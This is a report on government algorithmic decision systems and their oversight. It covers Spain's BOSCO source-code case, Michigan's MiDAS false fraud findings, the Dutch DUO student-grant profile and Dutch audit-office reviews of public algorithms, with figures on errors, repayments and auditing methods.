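Spain's BOSCO software decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill. It applies eligibility rules instead of estimating a risk, and no official reconsiders the result. Existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018. About 1.5 million then qualified, compared with 2.4 million under the earlier scheme, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the free software campaign group FSFE. The rules had also become stricter, so that fall does not show how many people BOSCO wrongly rejected.

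One of the people BOSCO rejected was a widowed pensioner who qualified regardless of her income, according to AlgorithmWatch's account, which FSFE repeats. She contacted the newsroom Civio, which asked the ministry in 2018 for the software's specifications and source code.

The ministry did not reply to Civio's request. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to technical documents and test results but not to the code. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*, the documents were enough for it to find that the software was wrongly denying people the discount. Civio could compare the documents with the law to see where the design departed from it, but it needed the code to check whether the software followed the design.

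Two courts refused to order the release of BOSCO's code. The government cited intellectual property, although it had developed BOSCO itself, and security. A ministry official claimed that outsiders with the code could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency or get into the tax agency's data. Civio replied that the code should not contain the passwords to those databases. By 2024 the courts had ordered Civio to pay €3,500 in costs. The transparency council had meanwhile dropped its opposition to the release.

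In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio. The judges noted that an error in such a program can deny thousands of people something they are entitled to, whereas an official's mistake on a form usually affects one person. They accepted that publishing code can create security risks but said an agency can generally foresee them and design the software accordingly. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses the agency has missed. On intellectual property, the government had not explained what harm publication would do, and its claim was weaker because no company owned the program.

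The ruling does not require the release of all public-sector code. Courts still have to weigh the risks in each case, and they may be more hesitant to order release if a private supplier owns the code or if an official makes the final decision. Civio has since published an English translation of the ruling and many documents from the case, including the ministry's description of how BOSCO works. Civio's case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, lists the ruling that orders the code's release but not the code itself.

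### Whether a trade secret justifies an unchecked score

A company that has spent years on a statistical method has good reason to fear that a competitor will copy it. Houston's school district told the court that due process did not entitle the teachers to "put SAS out of business". Smith agreed, but said that SAS's trade secrets did not allow the district to violate teachers' rights. His remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The agency then has to choose between keeping the score secret and using it to make decisions with serious consequences.

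That choice is often unnecessary, because a person contesting a decision does not need to publish the model. A court can let her lawyer and an expert examine it under a confidentiality order, much as Winmill proposed for the test booklet. This is easier if the agency's contract provides for disclosure. The access must be good enough to reproduce the scores, which the Houston expert could not do. He would have needed the equations, the decision rules and assumptions, and the right data as well as the code. Some of that data was other pupils' test results, which is a separate reason for confidentiality.

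An agency that built its own tool has much less commercial interest to protect. Idaho's health department had no customers to lose if someone copied its budget formula, and Spain's ministry does not provide electricity discounts as a business.

### Whether people would game a known rule

The fear of gaming is harder to dismiss, but how serious the risk is depends on what people could do if they knew the rule. Disabled people can't change their age to get a larger care budget. They could exaggerate how much help they need, but in Idaho an assessor met them and checked their medical records, and in Arkansas a nurse observed them. Legal Aid of Arkansas published a list of important factors for people to read before their assessments. It advised them to describe their abilities realistically and bring recent medical records, which should make an honest assessment more accurate.

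The Houston school district scored teachers partly to influence their behaviour, since it wanted them to become more effective. If teachers could raise their scores without teaching better, for example by drilling pupils for the test, the measure was poor, and hiding the code would not fix that.

The argument is strongest for fraud detection. Suppose a fraudster knows the rule well enough to avoid every flag, and the agency checks 2% of unflagged claims at random. If she keeps the money when she escapes and loses it and pays a penalty when caught, her average gain is:

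0.98 × amount claimed − 0.02 × penalty

If an agency randomly checks 2% of claims, the penalty must be more than 49 times the amount claimed to make fraud unprofitable. If it checks 10%, the penalty must still be more than nine times that amount. Random checks alone are therefore a weak deterrent unless the agency makes many of them or imposes very harsh penalties. Britain's DWP and the Dutch government both faced this problem.

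Secrecy is an imperfect solution, however. A gang that files hundreds of false claims can probably learn part of a secret rule by watching which ones succeed, while an honest claimant who files one claim learns almost nothing. An agency can safely tell people afterwards which facts in their own case raised the score, without publishing the exact cut-off, so that they can correct any errors. And a fraudster gains nothing when judges or auditors read the model in confidence. The Dutch government's worry about gaming was a reason to keep SyRI's indicators from the public, but it did not justify leaving the court without evidence it could check.

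### What published code leaves out

BOSCO is unusually easy to check because the law specifies who should get the discount, so a reader can compare the code with the law. No law specifies how much Idaho should subtract from a care budget because of a person's age. A reader can see the $3,190.68 deduction in the formula but can't judge it without knowing whether people of that age need less care. The formula also doesn't show that the department used only a fifth of its original records to calculate such amounts. In Arkansas, anyone could read how many hours were assigned to each of the 23 groups, but the department had lost the data that might have justified those numbers.

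Recalculation has limits too. A Houston teacher who reproduced her score could have confirmed that SAS had calculated it correctly, but not whether a low score reflected bad teaching or an unlucky class that year. To find out how reliable the scores were, the district could have compared the same teachers' scores across several years and with lesson observations by people who had not seen the scores.

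Published code may also differ from the version that produced a decision. If the agency has kept a log of each case, an outsider can rerun a random sample to check that the versions match. But the rerun will repeat any mistake in the inputs. If a tax database has the wrong income for a household, correct code can still deny it the discount.

With BOSCO's code and rejected applicants' consent, Civio could run their details through the program and tell them whether they have grounds for an appeal. As with the French benefits fund's published model, though, Civio could not calculate from the code alone how often the software gets a case wrong. To estimate how many people across Spain BOSCO had wrongly rejected, it would need a random sample of the ministry's files and someone to work out the correct decision in each.

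## Detecting errors after launch, stopping the tool and repaying people

A tool can pass its tests and still go wrong later, when a database changes or officials start to treat its warnings as final decisions. For 22 months, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer find people guilty of fraud, and the state was still arranging compensation more than eight years after the practice ended. The Dutch student grant agency, DUO, used a flawed risk profile for over a decade and expects to be handling damages until 2030. Both agencies could have found their errors much sooner by checking a random sample of cases and acting on the result.

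### A monthly check with a threshold

Each month, staff should take a random sample of the tool's cases and decide them again without seeing the score, as in the test of officials' overrides. They should also contact some of the people in those cases, because a reviewer who only rereads the file will repeat any mistake in it.

The agency should decide before launch how many wrong findings will lead it to suspend the tool. Otherwise a manager who depends on the tool can excuse each bad month. Suppose an office accepts that 5% of its fraud findings are wrong, rechecks 200 a month and suspends the tool if 17 or more are wrong. If the true rate stays at 5%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about one month in 42. If the rate doubles to 10%, the office has about a 79% chance of suspending the tool in the first month. At two hours a file, the rechecks require two or three full-time staff.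 Much higher error rates can be detected with far fewer checks. If 70% of findings are wrong, a sample of 20 has a more than 99% chance of containing at least eight wrong ones.

One official needs the authority to suspend the tool, and a suspension should also halt debt collection in the doubtful cases. The agency also needs a fallback for when the tool is suspended. When the Dutch education minister stopped DUO from using its profile in 2023, DUO checked only a random sample of students and paused its open cases, according to Rijksoverheid's *Update controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2023).

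Tracking successful appeals is a cheaper way to detect errors, but a slow one, because a hearing may come a year after the mistake. The agency should record each result under the date of the original decision and the version of the tool used. It can then compare appeals over decisions the tool influenced with appeals over other decisions.

Stopping a tool, as Sweden did with its parental benefit model, does not help the people it has already flagged. To find and repay them, the agency needs a log that also shows who or what took each step in a case, how much money the agency took and how to reach the person. The agency has to keep this log for years, which is hard to reconcile with its duty to delete personal data it no longer needs. Storing the log in a separate archive that caseworkers cannot open would reduce the privacy risk.

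### How silence became fraud in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued in 2020 by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS handled suspected fraud.

MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported. The agency asked employers for weekly figures, but if it got only a total for the quarter, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks. For example, a claimant might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose his job and properly claim benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would assign him wages of $500 in every week, so he would seem to have hidden earnings in the eight weeks he claimed benefits.

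The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire about whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed the claim or reported for her, MiDAS found intentional fraud even if she denied any intent. It also found fraud if she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

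Many people had little chance of replying to MiDAS's questionnaires. The system looked back six years, so it sent them to people whose benefits had long since ended. Those who had chosen electronic contact got a generic email telling them to check their account, with no mention of fraud. For the others, the system kept writing to addresses even after the post office had returned earlier letters. Government Technology also reported signs that the agency had trouble transferring data from its 30-year-old mainframe. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the trouble.

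Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits with a penalty of two to four times the amount, plus interest of 1% a month. The state could seize tax refunds and part of the wages of anyone who didn't pay. It demanded $4,706 from one claimant, Khadija Cole, plus a penalty of $18,824, based on wages of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case does not prove that the accusation was false, but the identical figures suggest that nobody had checked what she earned each week.

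### What the staff did

In some of these cases, MiDAS automated the whole process, from flagging a person as a suspect to issuing the guilty finding and sending the bill. In others, staff opened the investigation, recorded that the person had not replied, or issued the finding themselves.

The second group makes Michigan relevant to decision support. Staff who issued findings used the same decision trees as the computer, so they had little room to reach a different result. This was partly intended. A contractor, CSG, had recommended automation to overcome the reluctance of staff to find fraud, which they thought "too punitive on the claimant".

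Michelle Davison's case shows that a decision can carry employees' names without having been properly checked. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived, and a later letter to the same address came back. She then gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. Two and a half weeks later, the agency found that she had committed fraud. The record lists an employee's name beside every step except one. An examiner swore that he had decided the case himself, and his manager had approved the decision. Davison won her appeal in 2017.

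The agency gave inconsistent figures for how many cases the computer had decided. In connection with a lawsuit, it estimated that about 14.8% of the fraud findings might have been automatic. In its final review, it reported that the computer had resolved 40,195 of 62,784 cases, or 64%. The two figures probably rest on different definitions, since typing in a claimant's answers could count as human involvement. In one case, an employee entered a man's old answers, and about four hours later the computer moved his cases from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed", but a colleague testified that she saw no evidence of an automatic decision.

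### What the 93% covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a 2016 review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided, out of 53,633 it had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a later, fuller review, which covered unappealed findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

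| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer decisions in the 2016 review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer decisions in the full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases passed on to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

Investigators may have received clearer cases, so their lower rate does not prove that they halved the number of errors. They still let through almost 10,000 accusations that the agency later withdrew.

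A reversal also does not mean that the person was entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers reversed other findings for lack of evidence, including every finding that rested on a failure to reply. In the cases with some staff involvement, 72% of reversals by May 2017 concerned averaged wages, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so reviewers dropped the accusation unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some of those people may have cheated. The 93% therefore measures how often the agency could not support its accusation, which is what matters when the state takes someone's wages, but it overstates how many people had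 done nothing wrong.

### Why few people appealed

Claimants pursued appeals to a conclusion for only 4,955 of the fraud findings, about 7% of the total. Counting only successful appeals as errors would therefore have given an error rate of at most about 7%. The agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

People had 30 days to appeal, and some learned of the accusation only when their tax refund disappeared. Others got two notices with the same title and form number, which did not refer to each other and often had different case numbers. The fraud notice did not explain why the agency thought they had lied on purpose, and the notices did not mention that a person with a good reason could appeal late. Michigan Public (2015) reported on a man named Patterson, who hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had saved for his taxes and won, but someone who has just lost a job may not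 be able to afford a lawyer.

The outcomes of the appeals were a much better warning than the number of appeals. In February 2016 Michigan's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld 8% of the agency's findings of intentional misrepresentation, compared with 21% of its decisions in other disputes, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% included cases that judges dismissed, changed or sent back, so the figure does not show how many people were innocent. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so a high success rate can exaggerate the problem, while a low number of appeals can hide it. Checking a random sample of the findings avoids both errors.

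The Auditor General's second report, in April 2016, covered how the agency reached its findings. It said the agency needed to do more to obtain and consider supporting information and to give people the facts and reasons behind an accusation. The auditors classed this as a "material condition", their most serious category. They had already warned in July 2015, while the computer was still deciding cases, that the agency handled returned mail badly.

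The agency had other warnings in its own figures. The backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 in April 2015. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). This rise could in theory have meant that the new system was catching fraud that staff had missed. The agency could have checked by phoning a few dozen of the people paying, but an agency that takes in more money when it accuses more people has less reason to check.

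### From the off switch to the last cheque

Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed people, noticed the surge in fraud cases around the time MiDAS started. Claimants sued state officials in April 2015, and in August the agency stopped the computer from deciding fraud cases. In February 2017 the agency settled the suit, agreeing to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to delay collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

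By August 2017 the agency had finished its review and was refunding $20.8 million. In July the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Many people whose findings the agency reversed had never paid anything, and by May it had found that it owed a refund in only 13% of reversed cases. Critics in the state legislature objected that the refunds left out late-payment charges and court costs. In February 2019 the state was still looking for about 500 people it owed money, according to *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (State of Michigan, 2019).

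Compensation for further losses took much longer. The federal judge who described MiDAS in 2020 saw strong evidence that its procedures were unfair, but refused to let the claimants sue as one group because the system had failed them in different ways. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors, as FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* records. The four people still suing them had been sent notices and could appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful.

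A separate case in the state courts went better for claimants. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if the law gave them no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people share the money, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Most of the roughly 40,000 people the agency wrongly accused get nothing from the settlement, which covers those who had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs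 list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

The agency kept MiDAS, but staff now decide whether fraud occurred. Feathers writes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that more than 30 state legislators backed a 2021 bill to have an independent expert audit the system's code, but that the bill died in committee.

### Eleven years of home visits by DUO

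Michigan's system produced so many accusations that lawyers noticed them within months. DUO's errors came more slowly. DUO checks whether Dutch students who receive the larger grant for living away from their parents have really moved out. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, describes how DUO chose whom to check.

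DUO assigned risk points to every student on the higher grant, based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and sorted the students into six risk categories. Staff then picked students from the list for a home visit. An outside firm visited the address or asked the neighbours, and DUO used the firm's report to decide whether to reclaim money and impose a fine.

In *Antwoord op Kamervragen van de leden Kwint en Leijten* (Rijksoverheid, 2023), the ministry told parliament that municipalities and fraud investigators had helped develop the profile in pilots, and that DUO had refined it using checks in the pilot regions. If investigators in those regions mainly visited students they already suspected, such checks could only confirm their suspicions. The 2024 letter conceded that neither the profile nor the selection by staff rested on validated research, and that nobody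 had carefully evaluated or corrected either.

DUO had the data to evaluate how it selected students for checks, because it had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. Analysts who used those samples found that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance from the parents' home had some value, but only for certain distances and only for students at universities and universities of applied sciences. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents had therefore faced more checks than the evidence supported. Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, a study for DUO, nevertheless calls the profile effective. Both findings can be true, because a profile can uncover more misuse than random selection even if some of its criteria only add needless visits to certain groups.

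The disparity by migration background took longer to establish because DUO did not hold that information. In June 2023 journalists reported that 97.6% of the students in cases described by lawyers had a migration background, but students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample. The accountants PwC then found it likely that DUO had checked people in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin more often than the profile alone would explain. Algorithm Audit could compare the groups directly only after Statistics Netherlands supplied data on students' backgrounds.

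The researchers found that the profile labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff picked them for a home visit six times as often, so the human step that might have corrected the disparity made it worse. The researchers found no sign that individual officials did this deliberately. According to the minister's letter, working instructions may have caused it, such as the rule against sending investigators to student houses. If students of Dutch origin live in such houses more often, the rule shifts visits towards other students.

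The Dutch data protection authority published its report on DUO on 11 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Computable reports that the authority called the processing discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because DUO had no objective justification for its criteria. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) notes that the authority also faulted DUO for not evaluating how the algorithm worked.

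### Repaying everyone, including some who cheated

The minister decided the same day to cancel every fine and repayment demand that DUO had based on this selection between 2012 and June 2023. About 10,000 students would get their money back. Two weeks earlier a court had thrown out DUO's evidence in one case because DUO's selection of the student for a home visit was discriminatory. The minister expected other judges to do the same, and DUO had no other evidence about where these students had lived.

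Some of the 10,000 had lived with their parents while claiming the higher grant. The minister called paying them undesirable but saw no lawful way to exclude them. Michigan reviewed its cases one by one and upheld 30% of the findings. DUO could hardly have done the same, because a home visit now cannot show where a student lived in 2015. If DUO had selected people lawfully, it could have kept its sound decisions, so the missing evaluation also cost the state money that it had been right to reclaim.

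DUO would have helped few students by waiting for complaints. By November 2024, eight months after the government's apology, 23 people had asked DUO to reopen a closed case and about 80 still had cases pending. The minister therefore told DUO to contact people itself.

Repayments began in September 2025. They cost just over €47 million, and administering them was expected to cost another €14 million. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) adds a scheme for damages. The roughly 12,000 people who had a home visit but no fine or repayment demand will be offered €500 each. The 10,000 who had to pay can take €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment, which may result in a lower amount. The ministry expects this scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. DUO will run the scheme, although some former students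 doubted that it could judge claims against itself objectively. The ministry argued that one organisation could handle repayment and damages together, and set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

### The childcare benefits model and the recovery rules

A scoring tool caused only part of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose applications for manual checks, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this, for keeping data on applicants' second nationality for too long, and for using nationality in the search for organised fraud. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority a further €3.7 million over a separate system, a blacklist of suspected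 fraudsters.

The model influenced who was checked, but strict recovery rules determined what happened to a parent who failed a check. For years, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could have to repay the benefit for the whole year. If she had received €12,000 and could not account for €300, the tax authority could demand all €12,000, however it had selected her for the check. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but reducing the demand required a proportionate recovery rule, which would not by itself have ended the discrimination. The bill for repairing the affair runs to billions of euros and covers harm from both the model and the recovery rules, so it cannot serve as an estimate of what the model alone cost.

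### How long the errors lasted and what they cost

| | Michigan's MiDAS | DUO's risk profile |
|---|---|---|
| In use | October 2013 to August 2015 for automatic fraud findings | 2012 to June 2023, after pilots from 2009 |
| Who raised the alarm | Claimants' advocates and lawyers | Journalists and students' lawyers |
| Decisions put right | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed | Fines and demands against about 10,000 students, in progress |
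| Cost of repair | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | About €61 million for repayments and €80 million for damages |
| Repair ends | 2024 | 2030, according to the plan |

Neither agency found the problem itself. Michigan made about 2,000 findings a month that it later reversed, while DUO imposed about 70 fines or repayment demands a month that it now has to cancel. Many similar cases at once attract lawyers and reporters, but 70 students a month, spread across a country, can each believe that they were unlucky. Checking a monthly sample of decisions is therefore more important for an agency whose errors build up slowly, because outsiders are unlikely to notice them.

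Agencies that find errors late may also lack the records they need to repay people. DUO knows whom it visited from 2012 onwards, but not whom it visited in the pilots between 2009 and 2012. It may have visited up to 4,000 people in those pilots, and it probably changed the grant status of about 1,000 of them afterwards. They have the same right to a review as the others, but DUO cannot write to them, so it plans to put a notice on its website and wait for them to come forward.

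## What outside auditors and regulators can establish

The lawyers and journalists who exposed the errors in Michigan and at DUO could not get the agencies' files just by asking. Oversight bodies can demand much more, but several cannot order an agency to change anything.

### Who can demand what

The table shows typical powers, which differ between countries.

| | Can demand | Can order | What ends the inquiry |
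|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office | The agency's documents, interviews and usually access to its systems; access to a supplier depends on the law and the contract | Usually nothing, only recommend | A published report, sometimes with a follow-up years later |
| Data protection authority | Documents, access to premises and equipment, and any personal data it needs | Changes, a ban on using the data and, in some countries, fines on public bodies | A decision, or closure after the agency withdraws the tool |
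| Inspectorate | Case files, interviews and site visits within the service it supervises | Often nothing, though some can impose measures | A report |
| Ombudsman | Files and explanations from the agency | Usually nothing, only recommend | An opinion or a settlement |
| Court | Evidence relevant to the dispute, including code under a confidentiality order | Disclosure, an end to the practice, a new decision or damages | A ruling, a settlement or a rejected claim |
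| Journalist | Whatever freedom of information law gives to anyone | Nothing | Publication, or a refusal that costs too much to fight |

In principle, a data protection authority has the strongest combination of powers, because it can both see the personal data and ban its use. But it examines whether an agency may lawfully process the data, and it may drop that question once the agency withdraws the tool, as Sweden's authority did. Courts decide only the questions that the parties raise, so Poland's tribunal, for example, did not have to decide how often jobseekers' profiles were wrong.

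An inspectorate knows the service it examines and can check whether a tool works. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that in February 2026 inspectors from the Dutch justice ministry criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending. The service uses its algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year, for convicted prisoners and people awaiting trial. Its director, Jessica Westerik, called the findings "very confrontational" and said that much needed to be done. The inspection was part of a wider study that came only after the childcare benefits and student grant scandals.

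The Netherlands had all the bodies listed in the table while its tax authority was wrongly pursuing parents over childcare benefits. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that a parliamentary committee concluded in 2024 that the courts had offered no protection and that the hunt for fraud had gone largely unnoticed for years. Local government may be even harder to oversee. The Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) notes that local and regional bodies use most of the public sector's AI systems, while the auditors, ombudsmen and media that help elected councils scrutinise them have limited capacity and expertise.

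### Five perspectives and three algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has published its procedure for auditing algorithms in enough detail for other auditors to copy it. In 2020 it asked ministries to list algorithms that make predictions or prescribe actions and have a substantial effect on government decisions. The ministries listed 86, of which 29 made decisions automatically. Almost no ministry had a complete list of its own, and several told the auditors that this audit was their first step towards one.

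The Netherlands Court of Audit found no practical set of tests that covered everything it wanted to check, so it wrote one. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) describes five perspectives, each with its own risks.

| Perspective | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the agency recorded its agreements with outside suppliers? |
| Model and data | Does the data represent the people on whom the agency uses the algorithm? |
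| Privacy | Has the agency assessed the privacy risks? |
| IT controls | Do employees lose access when they leave or change jobs? |
| Ethics | Does the algorithm avoid discrimination? |

The framework has no separate list of questions on ethics, because the auditors linked ethical principles to questions under the other four headings. Most of the framework comes from existing rules, such as the GDPR and international IT security standards, so an agency that fails it has often neglected something it should already have been doing.

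The Court tried the framework on three algorithms. One was a decision tree that recommended extra checks on people's applications, another detected unusual objects for inspectors, and the third recognised faces at the entrance to a building. The auditors did not name the agencies, because they wanted to test the framework rather than judge anyone.

The auditors could analyse all three algorithms, and concluded that they were not black boxes to an independent auditor. However, two of the three owners could not prove that they had the IT risks under control. Where a ministry had outsourced an algorithm, the responsible minister had no information on its quality and referred the auditors to the supplier. The officials assumed that the supplier met the standards, but the auditors found no proof.

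In another case, the agency had not stored the data, to comply with privacy law. A contractor had checked the data before the algorithm ran, but the auditors could not check it afterwards, so they could not establish whether the algorithm was fair. The Court thought privacy law might have to change for complex algorithms. Archiving a random sample of cases might be enough, if the law allows it.

The 2021 report was also too reassuring. It said that the only algorithms making automatic decisions were simple ones with no substantial effect on citizens. Sixteen months later, the Court's next audit described four algorithms that affected people directly and made some decisions automatically, including decisions on rent allowance and state pensions. The first audit had relied on ministries to say which algorithms they had and what these did, and the ministries did not share a definition of an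 algorithm.

### Nine algorithms and six failures

For its second audit, the Court chose nine algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed especially likely to have problems. The result therefore does not show what share of all government algorithms would fail.

*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), published under the Court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, sets out the method. For each risk in the framework, the audited organisation explained what it did to limit the risk and supplied documents as evidence. The auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk, unless the context or another measure reduced it. At least two auditors made the first assessment, and the organisation could respond with more evidence. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the main points.

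| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photos | Failed: no clear agreements with the supplier, no way to check the software, no privacy assessment |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed: no check for bias, no privacy assessment, more data than necessary |
| Migration directorate of the justice ministry | Searches whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed: poor agreements with the supplier, no check for bias, weak IT controls |
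| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for pandemic business support | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps decide on rent allowance | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps decide on state pensions | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Driver testing office (CBR) | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to addresses | Passed |
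| Inlichtingenbureau | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare benefits | Passed |

The passport photo software was the clearest case of an agency that could not explain how its tool worked. The identity office did not know which features of a photo the software considered, so the auditors could not find out either. If the software rejected photos of people from some countries more often, nobody at the office would have known. The office replied that it had since solved its problem controlling the supplier, and that it had received no complaints. Few people whose photo is rejected are likely to suspect bias in the software, so the lack of complaints proves little. A better test, which would not require the code, would be to submit photos that trained staff consider acceptable, taken of people from different groups, and count how many the software rejects from each group.

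All six organisations that failed had weak IT controls, and could not say whether only authorised employees were able to access or change the data and the algorithm. If somebody changes a rule and the system does not record it, the agency may later be unable to explain why it refused a claim.

The auditors also found that organisations handling large numbers of cases often took the absence of error messages as proof that everything worked. But a program can apply the wrong rule to every claim without producing an error message. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency improved its model with experience, but it had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody could say whether it had rejected the right applications.

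All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. A pass means that an organisation has put safeguards in place. The collection agency, for example, had a written agreement with the vehicle registry about the quality of its service and regularly monitored the system's performance. But no step in the procedure measures how often an algorithm is wrong, so a welfare recipient who faces a check after a signal from the Inlichtingenbureau can't tell from the bureau's pass how many such signals are mistaken.

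### What happened to the algorithms that failed

The state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries' own IT and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed them, and the officers said they could. The Court welcomed the state secretary's intervention, but noted that several organisations did not fully accept its conclusions. It called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying. The Court could only suggest that the responsible minister ask them to deal with the risks.

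The police kept using their algorithm, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), for another three and a half years, then phased it out from December 2025, ten years after introducing it. CAS divided an area into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated the probability of a particular type of crime in each, based on the number of recent incidents in and around the square and the number of known suspects living nearby, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. The auditors had worried that such data could reflect earlier policing.

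In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* (2026), justice minister van Weel told parliament that the data had come from crimes reported by the public. That answers part of the concern, but people in some neighbourhoods may be less willing than others to report crimes. The minister said that CAS had helped some teams, but that its exact value was unclear and fixing its shortcomings was not worth the effort. He said the police dropped CAS because of a quality review they had started about 18 months earlier, and he did not mention the Court's audit.

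Progress was slower on the migration directorate's search tool, which finds names that sound alike so officials can recognise a person even if an earlier official spelled the name differently. In a letter to parliament, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2024) still rated the remaining risk as high and said it was auditing the tool again. It had also found weak IT controls in another algorithm, used for border checks on air passengers' details.

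### A good audit result without a known error rate

In 2026 the Court applied its framework to another police tool, iTrechter, which searches data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for suspicious patterns. The auditors followed a team that works on motorways. When a vehicle fits a profile of criminal behaviour, the officers get a "hit" and decide whether to follow it up. They need grounds for suspicion beyond the hit itself to use police powers.

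The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* examined 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires, although the Rekenkamer had criticised them for the same omission with CAS four years earlier. The software was also outdated, and the police had been planning for five years to replace it.

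The team did not track what its hits led to, so nobody could say how many the officers followed up, how many of those turned up anything, or what the tool's precision was. The Court could have asked the team to record the results of the next 200 hits it followed up. That would have shown how often those hits led to something, with a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points. It would not have shown whether officers chose the right hits to follow up.

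### What auditors need for machine learning

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first published their joint guidance, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020 and have since revised it. The guidance distinguishes between reviewing an agency's documents and testing the model. To review documents, an auditor needs to understand the main principles of machine learning and keep up with technical developments. To test the model, the auditor also has to understand common programming languages and use suitable software. Some knowledge of cloud services helps too, because many models run on them.

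Testing a scoring tool requires the model, suitable data and often the code. If privacy or security rules prevent the agency from handing these over, the auditors may be able to work on the agency's computers. That is a reasonable compromise as long as the auditors choose the tests. If the agency runs the tests and reports the results, the auditors are only reviewing documents.

The guidance warns that developers may focus on improving a numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness, transparency and the law. Such a measure can be very misleading, as VeriPol's 90% accuracy figure was.

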